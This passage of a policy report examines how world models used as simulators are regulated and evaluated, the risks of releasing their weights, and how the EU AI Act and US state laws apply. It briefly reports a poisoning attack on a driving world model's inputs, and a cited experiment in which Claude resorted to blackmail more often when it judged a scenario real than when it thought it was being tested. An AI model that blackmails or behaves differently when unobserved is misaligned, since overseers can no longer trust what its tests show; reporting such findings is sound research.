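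The record-keeping rules also focus on the data the manufacturer used to check the simulator, and don't clearly require a full account of the video used to train it. An authority might therefore see good results on wet roads without learning that the training footage contained hardly any skids.

For now, the EU's small-series scheme limits how many vehicles depend on this process, because manufacturers can register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each driverless type a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted that limit in March for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at up to 30 kilometres per hour, but left the credibility assessment unchanged. If the EU lifts the limit for robotaxis too, a mistake in one simulator could affect far more vehicles.

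### The UN rules and the US and UK positions

A United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved new rules for automated driving in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules come in two texts because countries approve vehicles in different ways. Draft UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise one another's official approvals. A global technical regulation can also serve countries without such approvals, including the United States.

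Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in December 2026. The United Nations (2026) sent it to member countries on 30 July, and it will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. It therefore cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring on the road than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. The quality of simulated evidence therefore matters more. The global text combines simulation with track and road tests, and a June proposal would require manufacturers to document each simulator's scope and limits (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

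Regulators have not settled how to judge simulator evidence across vehicle rules generally. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) reports that officials and industry groups at a workshop in May had yet to agree on credibility levels, safety margins and the skills that auditors need. A simulation expert may know how to check a model of a car's brakes but have no experience with a generative video model.

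The US supported the drafts and said in January that it intended to publish the global text for public comment. Public comment would let people criticise the rules but not see any company's simulations. American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, so no federal authority has to approve a design, or examine a simulator, before the vehicle goes on sale.

The UK also supported the drafts. Switzerland asked whether the provisions on approval authorities' competencies also covered authorities that accept another country's approval. The UK representative answered that they applied only to the authority that grants the approval. A country that recognises the approval may therefore depend on how well a foreign authority examined the simulator. The UK's funding for DriveSafeSim suggests that it sees checking world models as an unsolved problem.

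### Who sees the evidence?

Under the EU rules, different people see different parts of a manufacturer's evidence:

| Reader | Access |
|---|---|
| Approval authority | The simulation handbook and related data, with the option of physical tests |
| Technical service, a testing body that works for the authority | What it needs to carry out the assessment |
| Other EU authorities and the European Commission | Reports on safety problems after approval, and supporting data on request |
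| Public | No general right to the handbook or the simulator's results in the credibility rules |

The manufacturer has to deliver the handbook "together with the corresponding release" of the simulator. Read literally, this would give the authority a copy of the simulator, but the rules don't specify whether access through the manufacturer's own servers would be enough. Access to a working simulator matters because it would let the authority run scenes of its own choice, while the handbook describes only those the manufacturer chose.

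The approval certificate lists documents that people can obtain "upon request", but the form does not specify who may ask. A researcher might get some information this way, but can't count on getting the simulator's results, which manufacturers are likely to treat as trade secrets.

Authorities can also check the simulator against what happens on the road. Manufacturers must report serious incidents without delay and send a yearly report showing that the vehicle performs as well as it did in the original assessment. If the vehicle has more near-crashes than the simulator predicted, authorities can ask for the supporting data. This check works only after the vehicles are on public roads.

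Zhang, Wald and colleagues warn that a public agency buying a self-driving shuttle may need simulation to test rare dangers, but the best simulator for that shuttle is often the seller's own. If the agency can't inspect the simulator, the seller has both built the shuttle and decided that it works. They recommend that someone independent run the evaluation and choose the test conditions. Choosing the conditions is essential because an independent tester who uses only the seller's scenes will probably repeat the seller's results.

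### Checking simulated results with RoboArena

The vehicle rules do not cover robot arms, but researchers have built a shared system for testing the policies that control these arms. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of real robots at seven academic institutions. A tester arranges a scene, writes an instruction and runs two policies without knowing which is which. The tester then scores both and chooses the better one.

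A company can take part without sharing its policy's weights. The policy stays on the company's server, receives camera images over the internet and sends back actions. Before a policy joins the network, a trained tester tries it in several scenes to make sure it won't damage the robots.

RoboArena turns the choices into a ranking. The standard method gives each policy a strength θ and estimates the chance that testers will prefer policy A to policy B:

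P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θA − θB))

If A's strength is greater by 1, testers should prefer A about 73% of the time. Atreya and colleagues extended the formula to account for differences in task difficulty and for policies that are good at particular tasks.

The study covered seven policies and 612 paired comparisons. After each comparison, testers also tried the other five policies on the same task, for a total of 4,284 attempts. The team used the scores from all these attempts to produce a reference ranking. RoboArena's paired comparisons matched this ranking better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. The reference ranking came from the same scenes as RoboArena's own results, which somewhat favoured RoboArena, but the case for testing in many different places is still strong.

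Google DeepMind or another robot developer could use a network like this to check a simulator. The company would first publish the simulator's predicted ranking of policies, and the testers would then run the same policies on real robots. The company would find it hard to explain away a wrong prediction, because it would not have chosen the scenes or known the results in advance.

But RoboArena has limits as a safety test. All seven policies in the study were already public, so the study did not show whether companies would submit private ones. It used only one type of robot arm, while the Veo study used a two-armed robot. RoboArena's testers choose their own scenes, which makes it hard to change one condition at a time. The team has not tested what would happen if testers tried to manipulate the ranking.

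A ranking also doesn't show how often a policy causes harm. A policy that fails in 2% of scenes would fail only about 12 times in 612 scenes, too few to judge a simulator precisely. And testers can't put a person's hand next to the red block to see whether the robot hits it, so they need props or a simulator for scenes like that.

### What an open simulator can add

A reviewer could run the company's policy in an open world model post-trained for a similar vehicle or robot. The company could host the policy on its own server, as in RoboArena. The reviewer would choose the scenes and could run as many as the budget allowed.

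The main objection is that an open simulator lacks the company's data. Zhang, Wald and colleagues note that a seller's simulator draws on private details of the seller's sensors, operating records and known failures. Waymo, for instance, trained its world model to imitate the lidar on its own cars. If a Waymo car hit a pedestrian in an open simulator, the company could argue that the simulated lidar was wrong, and it might be right. Agreement between the two simulators would not show that either is correct, because both could make the same mistake. In the WorldRoamBench tests, open models were very poor at making solid objects stop the user.

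An open simulator can still help a reviewer decide which scenes to test in reality. In the example with 10,000 scenes, 9,782 succeeded in the company's simulator, but 80 of those failed in reality. A reviewer who tested the 9,782 scenes at random would find one of these missed failures about once in every 122 trials.

Now suppose an open simulator detects half of the 80 missed failures and wrongly reports failure in 5% of the 9,702 safe scenes. It would flag 40 real failures and about 485 safe scenes. A reviewer who tested only these 525 scenes would find a missed failure about once in every 13 trials, roughly nine times as often as by choosing at random from all 9,782. The open simulator in this example has five times the false alarm rate of the company's and is much less accurate, but it is useful because it makes different mistakes. If it missed the same failures as the company's simulator,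 it would find none of the 80.

The reviewer can then take the disputed scenes to a test track or a robot lab. The company would hand over its simulator's prediction before each trial, so that it could not adjust the prediction afterwards. This would show how each prediction compares with the real result, which a matching total conceals, and the company would not have to release its weights or training data. It would have to accept the reviewer's choice of scenes and let the reviewer publish the simulator's wrong predictions.

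## What risks does releasing the weights add?

Once a developer publishes a world model's weights, it can't take back the copies, see how people use them or fix a flaw for everyone at once. How much harm the release adds depends on what people could already do without it. The added harm from deceptive video is probably small today, because free video generators already exist. The added harm from weapons testing is close to zero, because open models still get basic physics wrong. The added harm may be largest when people use the models to train autonomous machines such as drones, because filters and watermarks offer little protection there.

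### What the developer can no longer do

When people used Project Genie to imitate Nintendo's games in January 2026, Google could block Mario worlds for every user because the model ran on its own servers. A developer that publishes its weights can't do this for copies that run on other people's computers. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, explain that the developer can ask download sites to remove the files, but people keep the copies they have and can share them directly. Limiting who may download a model doesn't help much either. Meta offered its first LLaMA language model only to approved users, but copies were circulating publicly by March 2023.

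Copies of released weights can spread fast. By July 2026, within two months of the release, the Hugging Face page for the 16-billion-parameter version of *Cosmos 3* showed 220,518 downloads in a month. Others had already published 13 further-trained versions and nine compressed ones. The number of people with a copy is probably much lower, because one user can download the model many times.

The developer also can't see how people use the model, because it has no access to the inputs or outputs when they run it on their own computers or on rented ones. But Kapoor and colleagues note that companies that specialise in hosting models know which ones their customers are running, so a developer could ask those companies to watch for abuse.

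Anyone with the weights can also switch off the guardrails or retrain the model until it stops refusing.

### How one flaw reaches several models

A flaw in published weights can end up in other organisations' models. The generator in *Cosmos 3* uses a video encoder from Alibaba's Wan2.2. So does MBZUAI's PAN 2, according to the Korean developer site PyTorchKR's *MBZUAI, LLM이 행동 시간표를 쓰고 29B 확산 모델이 영상으로 옮기는 오픈 월드* (2026).

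This encoder compresses each block of 16 × 16 pixels, over four frames, from 3,072 colour values to 48 numbers, a 64-fold reduction. If it tended to lose the thin rim of a wet glass, NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 and a university's model in Abu Dhabi could both have that flaw. NVIDIA left the encoder unchanged while training Cosmos 3, so that training could not have fixed it. LingBot-World started from another Wan2.2 model and may have inherited different flaws.

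Kapoor and colleagues compare this kind of dependence to Meltdown and Spectre, two security flaws that affected a large share of the world's computers because so many used processors based on Intel or ARM designs. They argue that open weights reduce the danger because people customise open models, which makes them less alike. Their argument is plausible for the parts people retrain, but not for an encoder they copy unchanged.

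Closed models can spread flaws too. Waymo built its world model on Genie 3, so Waymo's model may have inherited some of Genie's mistakes. But Google knows that Waymo uses Genie and can warn the company, while Alibaba has no list of everyone who has copied Wan2.2.

### How to measure the added harm

Kapoor and colleagues propose judging a release by its marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Suppose people make 1,000 abusive clips a month with existing tools. A developer then publishes a new model, and people use it to make 300 clips a month. If the monthly total rises only to 1,050, the marginal harm is 50 clips, because people would have made the other 250 anyway.

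Their test has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They compared seven earlier studies of misuse with these steps and found six incomplete. They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk to be low for software that finds security holes, partly because defenders can use the same tools, but considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. These findings date from early 2024 and concern language and image models, so they are more useful as a guide to method than as a guide to today's risks.

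The added risk depends heavily on whether an analyst compares an open world model with older editing software, with open models that people already have, or with the same model behind a company's filters. For the last comparison, Kapoor and colleagues say the analyst should check how well the filters work rather than assume that a closed model is safe.

The baseline for measuring added harm also changes with each release. If ten releases in a row each raise the harm by 5% over the one before, each increase looks minor, but together they raise it by 63%. An analyst should therefore also compare the harm after each release with the level at a fixed starting date.

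### Deceptive and abusive video

Kapoor and colleagues based their conclusion about sexual images on facts specific to image generators. People could adapt an open model to depict a particular person, and non-experts could use the adapted version. Many of these models ran on a phone or laptop. Online platforms could take down the images and the adapted models, but nobody could recall the general models.

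Someone who wants to spread a fake news clip or humiliate an acquaintance needs only a finished video, and open generators such as Wan2.2 could already make one before LingBot-World existed. LingBot-World therefore adds little to this threat. PAN 2 makes clips of up to 20 seconds, but PyTorchKR reports that a full-length clip needs 107.4 GiB of memory on a single graphics card. Lower-memory settings exist for 48 GB cards, but that is still far more memory than an ordinary laptop has.

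Interactive world models add the ability to respond to the viewer. A fake scene could deceive someone for longer if it changed convincingly when they asked to see it from another side. Current open models are poorly suited to faking a particular person this way. In the WorldRoamBench tests, LingBot-World 2.0's characters often disappeared or changed size. The marginal risk therefore looks small now, but it would rise if an open model could keep people's appearance stable during live use, especially if it could do so on a single consumer graphics card.

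### Rehearsing an attack

Tran (2026) makes the most detailed case for worrying about military uses, in *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. States already simulate nuclear, aerodynamic and hypersonic weapons, but each simulator covers one field, is classified, and relies on decades of test results. Tran argues that a robust world model could learn how physical systems behave in general, so a state would need fewer test sites and specialists, but more data and computing power. States without a long record of weapons tests would gain most.

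Tran makes a related argument about industrial sites such as power stations and factories. Getting into their control systems is often easier than knowing how to cause a specific physical effect once inside. A world model trained on data from similar sites might give attackers some of that knowledge, though they would still have to study their target.

These arguments are about what a better model could do. Tran gives no example of a world model that has helped anyone design a weapon or attack a plant, and today's open models are far from being able to help with either. The WorldRoamBench results showed that they are poor at making walls solid, and NVIDIA warns that *Cosmos 3* only approximates the laws of physics and contact between objects. Weapons engineers already have more accurate tools, so publishing these weights gives them almost no extra help.

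In the industrial case, an attacker would need the plant's own sensor data, which is hard to get and isn't in general video models. An attacker who had stolen that data could save some work by starting from open weights, but the theft would add more to the risk than the release of the weights.

Rehearsing a route through a building needs less accurate physics. But a game engine already allows that, and its walls are solid.

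### Training autonomous machines

Drones rely heavily on GPS, and Tran notes that jamming routinely disrupts them in Ukraine. Without GPS, older attack drones estimate their position from their own movement, and newer ones try to match camera images to the terrain. Tran expects that a world model could give a drone a fuller picture of its surroundings from its own sensors, allowing it to steer without an outside signal.

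Access to the weights matters more here than in the other two cases because the developer has to fit the model to a particular machine. NVIDIA's *Cosmos3 Nano* lists four action formats for the version of Cosmos 3 on NVIDIA's servers, one for vehicles and three for robots that handle objects, but none for drones. Someone with the weights could train a new input layer for a drone's controls. Meta adapted V-JEPA 2 to a robot arm with a small set of recordings, which suggests that this kind of training can require little data, although flying is a different problem.

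The added risk could be substantial compared with access through NVIDIA's servers, but it is smaller compared with what was already public, including V-JEPA 2 and conventional flight simulators. Tran's paper doesn't estimate how much time or money a world model would save a drone maker, so it can't be used to quantify the risk. A release would probably help small states and armed groups most, provided they had suitable recordings, because a wealthy state could train its own model anyway.

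Content filters are of little use against this threat because the same training could prepare a drone to find a lost hiker or to carry a bomb, and the footage might look identical. Cosmos 3 can also output movements as numbers, and NVIDIA does not watermark these even on its own service. Defences would have to focus on the drone, its parts or its operator.

### Corrupted training and Tran's questions for governments

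Tran also describes an attack on the companies that use world models. In February 2026 researchers altered the spatial data that a driving world model takes as input, which made vehicles appear or vanish in the generated video. Evaluators judged the targeted attack successful in up to 55% of videos, with 100 videos per experiment. The altered videos still looked normal. Training driving software on them reduced its planning performance by roughly 20% and its object detection by about 4%.

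This is the strongest evidence in the paper because it comes from an experiment on a world model. Public weights would let an attacker practise privately on an exact copy of the model, but they would also let a car maker test the model against the same attack before relying on it.

More speculatively, Tran suggests that an AI agent with a good world model might become better at recognising when it is being tested. Tran cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of cases when it concluded that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% when it thought it was being tested. The experiment involved only text, so it offers little evidence about robots.

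The paper ends with questions for policymakers and proposes no specific measures. Tran asks which rules already cover world models, who should certify them for military use or critical infrastructure, and how regulators should treat failures that appear only after deployment. There is already a gap in the US Defense Department's manual on testing AI-enabled systems, which requires tests under hostile conditions but doesn't require testers to check whether the simulated world a system trained in was trustworthy.

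Tran's last question is whether rival states are prioritizing world models. Chinese researchers listed them as a priority in a 2025 research roadmap, and in March 2026 a US congressional commission warned that export controls on chips do not stop China from collecting industrial data from its factories. Keeping American weights private would not limit China's access to that data either.

Tran does not discuss whether developers should publish weights, and most of the paper's concerns apply to closed models as well. For example, a government can buy or build a closed model for its weapons programme. Tran acknowledges that nobody has yet produced a comprehensive assessment of what world models mean for national security.

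### Recorded misuse

In the documented incidents that Kapoor and colleagues cite, people used open image generators to make sexual images of real people. Tran describes no comparable incident with a world model.

That is only weak reassurance. The developer of an open model can't see how people use it, and it may be impossible to tell which program made a fake video found online. Misuse of a model to train a drone would be even harder to detect, because the public might see neither the simulated footage nor the finished software. The models are also new. MBZUAI, for example, published PAN 2 only in November 2026.

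### Which safeguards come with the weights?

A developer can filter harmful material out of the training data, ship a guardrail with the model, watermark its output, or delay the release until people have tested it. NVIDIA's two versions of Cosmos 3 show how much changes when users run the model themselves:

| Safeguard | Cosmos 3 as a download | Cosmos 3 Nano on NVIDIA's servers | LingBot-World 2.0, according to its model card |
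|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Yes | Yes | No mention |
| Guardrail | Yes, but optional | Mandatory | No mention |
| Watermark | Not among the listed guardrails | Mandatory | No mention |
| Delayed release | Smallest model followed after seven weeks, with no safety reason given | Does not apply | Some versions followed after two months, with no safety reason given |

NVIDIA describes its data filtering at length in the model card for *Cosmos 3*. It compared files with databases of known child abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. It also used classifiers to find other sexual content, violence, hate speech and weapons, and people reviewed some of the datasets. NVIDIA acknowledges that filtering at this scale can't catch everything.

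Outsiders can't check the result because they don't have the footage. The card gives more detail about the footage's origin than the technical report, which refers to "diverse data sources." The card lists 340 million samples as YouTube video but doesn't identify the videos.

Filtering can also conflict with physical safety. NVIDIA removed "unsafe control sequences" from its robot data, but a robot maker may want a model that can predict what an unsafe movement would do. NVIDIA did keep many failed robot attempts, so it evidently didn't remove every bad action. The right filter also depends on the product. Shooting and archery are ordinary in a game, for example, and Gao and colleagues advertise both among the new actions in LingBot-World 2.0.

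The guardrail that comes with Cosmos 3 dates from the first generation of Cosmos. Its prompt classifier is adapted from Llama 2, a 2023 language model, and covers 13 categories of risk. NVIDIA warns in *Cosmos-1.0-Guardrail* that the classifier may misjudge prompts. On NVIDIA's own service, by contrast, users can't turn off the screening, and the service refuses a request if the check for child abuse material doesn't finish. Images and videos from the service carry Google's SynthID watermark, but NVIDIA says that resizing, re-encoding or other editing may affect detection.

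Robbyant, Ant's robotics company, released LingBot-World 2.0 in stages, with the fast 14-billion-parameter model on 9 July and the remaining versions on 10 September (Robbyant, 2026). The version best suited to live use came first, so the order probably reflects what was ready rather than a safety plan. The company says it won't release its own deployment software, but it directs users to two alternatives. The licence forbids commercial use, but this will deter games studios more than people who want to use the model for fraud.

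PyTorchKR lists four components for PAN 2: a language model that plans the action, a text encoder, a video generator and the encoder from Wan2.2. None is a filter or a watermark, though MBZUAI may provide safeguards separately. The user chooses the language model, so whether PAN 2 refuses a request could depend on that choice.

There is little evidence from 2025 and 2026 on how well such safeguards work. NVIDIA says it tested Cosmos 3 for remaining safety gaps after training, but its model card gives no failure rates. The SafeGen-Bench results from 2026 are for ordinary video generators. Because NVIDIA publishes the files, a university could test the Cosmos guardrail directly by giving it a fixed set of harmful and harmless prompts and counting its mistakes.

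Releasing the weights also leaves responsibility for safety unclear. Kapoor and colleagues observed in 2024 that open-model developers and their users had no settled way of dividing safety work, and they asked developers to state which precautions they leave to others. NVIDIA does this in its model card for Cosmos 3, which makes users responsible for adding guardrails and other safety mechanisms before they deploy the model.

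### Scrutiny after an irreversible step

Supporters of open release argue that it lets many people look for flaws, including by studying the weights directly. Kapoor and colleagues add that researchers can keep the exact version they studied, while companies regularly retire closed models, which makes experiments on them impossible to repeat. Some research also needs a model without filters, and Kapoor and colleagues cite a project that simulated people's online behaviour, including toxic speech.

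Open weights also reduce dependence on a few companies. A robot maker with its own copy can keep working if the supplier raises its prices or closes its service. *Advancing Open-source World Models* explains the release of LingBot-World as an effort to narrow the gap between open and closed technology. But Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open models will reduce the power of the few companies that supply chips and computing power, and several leading open world models themselves rely on Alibaba's work.

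Critics object that this scrutiny comes too late. If outside researchers took two months to find a serious flaw in Cosmos 3's 16-billion-parameter model, people would have downloaded the model about 441,000 times in that period at July's rate. NVIDIA could publish a corrected version, but it couldn't make anyone switch. Supporters can answer that the same flaw might stay hidden for years in a closed model. It might, but once someone found it, the company could fix it for every customer.

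The marginal-risk test can't settle this argument on its own. Kapoor and colleagues point out that it doesn't compare harms with benefits or consider the downsides of keeping a model closed. It also covers only harms that someone has thought of.

It can, however, help a developer decide when to let outsiders examine the weights before publishing them. If a new model does roughly what existing open models do, delaying its release achieves little, because anyone who wants to misuse such a model can use an older one. A review is worth more when the release would add an ability that no open model has, such as simulating collisions reliably or providing ready-made controls for drones. The review would delay the release by some weeks, and reviewers would miss some problems, but the developer could still act on the ones they found.

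## What do the laws ask of open and closed world models?

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of "general-purpose" AI models. These duties apply to most world models that turn text into video, but probably not to those that respond only to actions or output no media. Developers of open models are exempt from some of the duties, unless the model is among the most heavily trained. California and New York set their training-compute thresholds a thousand times higher than the EU's threshold for general-purpose models, so their laws apply to world-model developers mainly because some of them also make language models. China regulates AI services offered to the public more than the models behind them. None of these laws gives outside researchers a general right to test a model.

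### Which world models the AI Act covers

The Act defines a general-purpose model by its generality and range of tasks, but sets no numerical threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally count a model if its training took more than 10²³ operations (single calculations such as a multiplication) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into pictures or video. The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

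Large developers pass 10²³ operations quickly. A cluster of 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, each doing 3.5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would get there in about eight hours. The outcome for a large world model therefore depends mostly on what it can generate.

Text-to-video models are the simplest case. Cosmos 3 turns text into video and also writes text, and NVIDIA used far more than 10²³ operations to train it, so it almost certainly counts. Genie 4 also works from typed descriptions, and although its training compute is secret, a model of that quality very probably took more than 10²³ operations to train.

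A model driven only by actions fails the second half of the test. In the first Cosmos family, only some models pass it. According to *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), the base models with 7 and 14 billion parameters generate video from text, while those with 4 and 12 billion predict video from earlier video and cannot process language. NVIDIA then made versions of the second pair that accept text, but it is unclear whether these count as text-to-video models, because they also need a starting video.

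A latent model such as V-JEPA 2 outputs neither text nor pictures, so it fails the test too. The European Commission similarly places outside the rules a model trained with 10²⁴ operations only to simulate weather or physical systems. But Chatellier notes that V-JEPA 2 can answer questions about a video when someone connects it to a language model. The combination could fall under the rules even though the world model alone does not.

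The Commission allows exceptions in both directions. A model that does not meet the criterion still counts if it performs a wide range of distinct tasks well. A latent model that could plan for robot arms, cars and drones might qualify, but today's models work over short horizons and need post-training for each machine.

This test suits chatbots better than robots. The general-purpose rules cover a model that only makes holiday videos, yet they can exclude a latent model that steers a warehouse robot, even though that model could contribute to an injury. Other rules may cover the robot itself, but they would not require the model's developer to publish anything about the training data.

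### Did the first Cosmos models pass 10²⁵?

The Act has stricter duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose advanced capabilities could cause harm on a large scale. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission lets developers estimate the total from their hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the training time in seconds, H each chip's top speed and U the share of that speed it achieves in practice. NVIDIA reports that it trained all the models in *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* on 10,000 H100 chips over three months. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds. The Commission uses 989 trillion operations per second as an H100's top speed, and 35% of that is about 3.5 × 10¹⁴:

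10,000 × 7.8 × 10⁶ × 3.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁵

The whole family may therefore have used more than twice the threshold. But the threshold applies to each model separately, so at this utilisation 2.7 × 10²⁵ is an upper bound for any one of them. If NVIDIA had divided the compute among the four base models in proportion to their size, the largest would have received 14/37 of it, or about 1.0 × 10²⁵, which is too close to the threshold to tell whether the model exceeds it. The real figure would be lower if some chips stood idle, and higher if the chips ran at the 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes in its examples.

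The Commission counts a developer's later training of its own model as part of the original model's lifecycle, so a fine-tuned version doesn't count as a new model. The compute used to train a version that also accepts video therefore adds to the base model's total. NVIDIA has until 2 August 2027 to comply because these models were on the EU market before 2 August 2025.

### Cosmos 3 and the compute it inherited

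Cosmos 3 Super looks well below the threshold if one leaves out the compute used to train the model it started from. NVIDIA trained the Cosmos 3 Super generator on 19.8 trillion tokens in the two main stages. *Cosmos 3* reports that each chip did 673 trillion operations a second and processed about 7.6 million tokens an hour. That works out at 3.2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ for the two stages.

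The Commission also offers a shortcut for some large language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For the 32 billion parameters in Super's generator, the shortcut gives 3.8 × 10²⁴. This estimate is probably too low because it ignores the work of comparing tokens with one another, which is considerable when a model processes 74,000 at a time.

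However, when the European Commission assesses systemic risk, it also counts the compute behind any weights a developer starts from. Super started from Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. Alibaba has reported training its Qwen3 language models on about 36 trillion tokens. If that applies to the model NVIDIA used, the shortcut gives another 6.9 × 10²⁴:

| Model | NVIDIA's own training | Inherited from Qwen | Total |
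|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 Super | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | About 3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | About 5 × 10²⁴ |

On these estimates, Super is over the threshold and Nano is not. Super would still be slightly over, at 1.1 × 10²⁵, with the lower figure for NVIDIA's own training. But the Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true value, and an error that large could put Super on either side of the threshold.

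A developer that passes the threshold has to notify the Commission within two weeks. It can argue that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones, and NVIDIA would have a fair case. In NVIDIA's own tests, Super scored 73.7 for general reasoning, against 77.5 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Super scored 79.3 on questions about driving, against Gemini's 47.2, so the outcome could depend on which abilities the Commission considers. NVIDIA's guardrail would not help its case, because the Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to exclude a model.

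### Which duties fall away for an open model

The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out which duties an open-source developer escapes:

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give authorities technical documents on request | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documents to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
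| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect against theft | No | No | Yes |

If Super has systemic risk, NVIDIA therefore loses the benefit of having released it openly. Some of the extra duties also fit open weights badly. For example, a developer can hardly protect weights from theft once anyone can download them.

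To qualify for the exemption, a developer has to publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and share the model. The developer can't charge for any of this. The test is looser than the Open Source Initiative's definition because it doesn't require training code or detailed information about data. Cosmos 3 Nano could therefore count as open source under EU law but fail the Initiative's standard.

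The European Commission rules out licences that forbid commercial use, so Ant Group's LingBot-World 2.0 would not qualify. The Commission does allow proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses. A clause like the one about guardrails in NVIDIA's older licence might therefore be allowed, although the Commission has not given that example.

The ban on charging also covers indirect payment. A developer loses the exemption if people can use its model only through a website with ads, or if it collects personal data from people who download the model, unless the data is strictly for security. The developer may still sell optional services. NVIDIA's chip sales probably don't count as payment for Cosmos, since people can get the weights without buying a chip from NVIDIA. The exemption therefore leaves room for a company to give away a model and profit from products and services used with it.

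Under the guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU market and another company builds the model into a product and sells it there, that company takes on the duties instead of the developer. Tencent's licence for HunyuanWorld 1.0 excludes the EU, so Tencent can publish the weights for most of the world while avoiding these duties.

A company that keeps a model private may still have to follow the rules. The Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for a process essential to a product or service it provides to others. A robot maker that tests its products in a private text-to-video simulator could therefore have duties even if no customer sees the simulator. The company could argue that the simulator does only one narrow job and so isn't general-purpose.

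### Who is responsible after further training?

A company that trains someone else's model further becomes responsible for the result only if it makes a significant change. The Commission usually considers a change significant if the further training used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

NVIDIA passed that mark with Super by using more than 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the estimated compute for Qwen. A robot maker that post-trains Super almost certainly won't use a third of Super's total compute. When NVIDIA adapted Super to animate pictures, it used about 50 billion tokens, or roughly 1.6 × 10²² operations, and a third of Super's total is about 270 times that.

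This spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but compute is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Meta used less than 62 hours of recordings to teach V-JEPA 2 to predict the effects of a robot's actions. A similar change to a general-purpose model would make it far more useful for robotics but would use much less compute than the one-third threshold.

Under the same rule, a company that becomes responsible for a modified model has to summarise only the data it added. NVIDIA could describe its own videos and leave Qwen's training data to Alibaba, so a researcher looking for the source of an error would have to consult both companies' summaries.

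### What changed in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through Regulation 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives its history). DLA Piper (2026) confirms that the rules for general-purpose models remain. The larger changes concern "high-risk" AI systems, such as some safety components of machines. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that many of the deadlines for these systems have moved to 2027 and 2028. The delay gives companies that use world models in such systems more time to prepare, but it also means reviewers will wait longer for the documents. Driverless vehicles mostly fall under separate safety rules.

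The amendments also gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the general-purpose rules, sole responsibility for supervising AI systems made by the same company as the general-purpose model inside them, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). The AI Office would normally supervise Genie 4 because Google makes both the model and the system. If a separate company builds a robot on Cosmos 3, the AI Office supervises NVIDIA's model, while national authorities generally supervise the robot.

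Article 50 of the Act requires providers of AI systems that generate video, pictures, sound or text to mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Open-source systems are not exempt. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reports that the amendments also extended the grace period for transparency duties such as this one. The guardrails NVIDIA lists for the downloadable Cosmos 3 do not include a watermark, so a company that uses the model to build a video product for the EU will probably have to add one.

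### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier" models, which it defines as broadly capable models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of the law's duties apply only to developers of such models with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting their affiliates. New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds. The cluster that trained the first Cosmos models would need about 11 months to reach 10²⁶ operations.

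| Law | In force | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to the other two, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

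The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarises the duties in all three states. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois audits as the first any state has required.

No published figure shows a world model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Cosmos 3 Super used about an eighth of that, even including the compute it inherited. World Labs' parent company is now AMD, which has revenue far above $500 million, but World Labs would need to train its 14-billion-parameter Atlas on about 1,200 trillion tokens to pass the 10²⁶ threshold.

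Google is almost certainly a large frontier developer because of its Gemini language models, although it doesn't publish their training compute. Meta is harder to judge. Its Muse Spark 1.2 uses 42 billion parameters at a time, so by the Commission's shortcut, it would have needed nearly 400 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. Meta could still qualify through a larger, unreleased model. NVIDIA has enough revenue, but would be covered only if one of its other models passed 10²⁶ operations.

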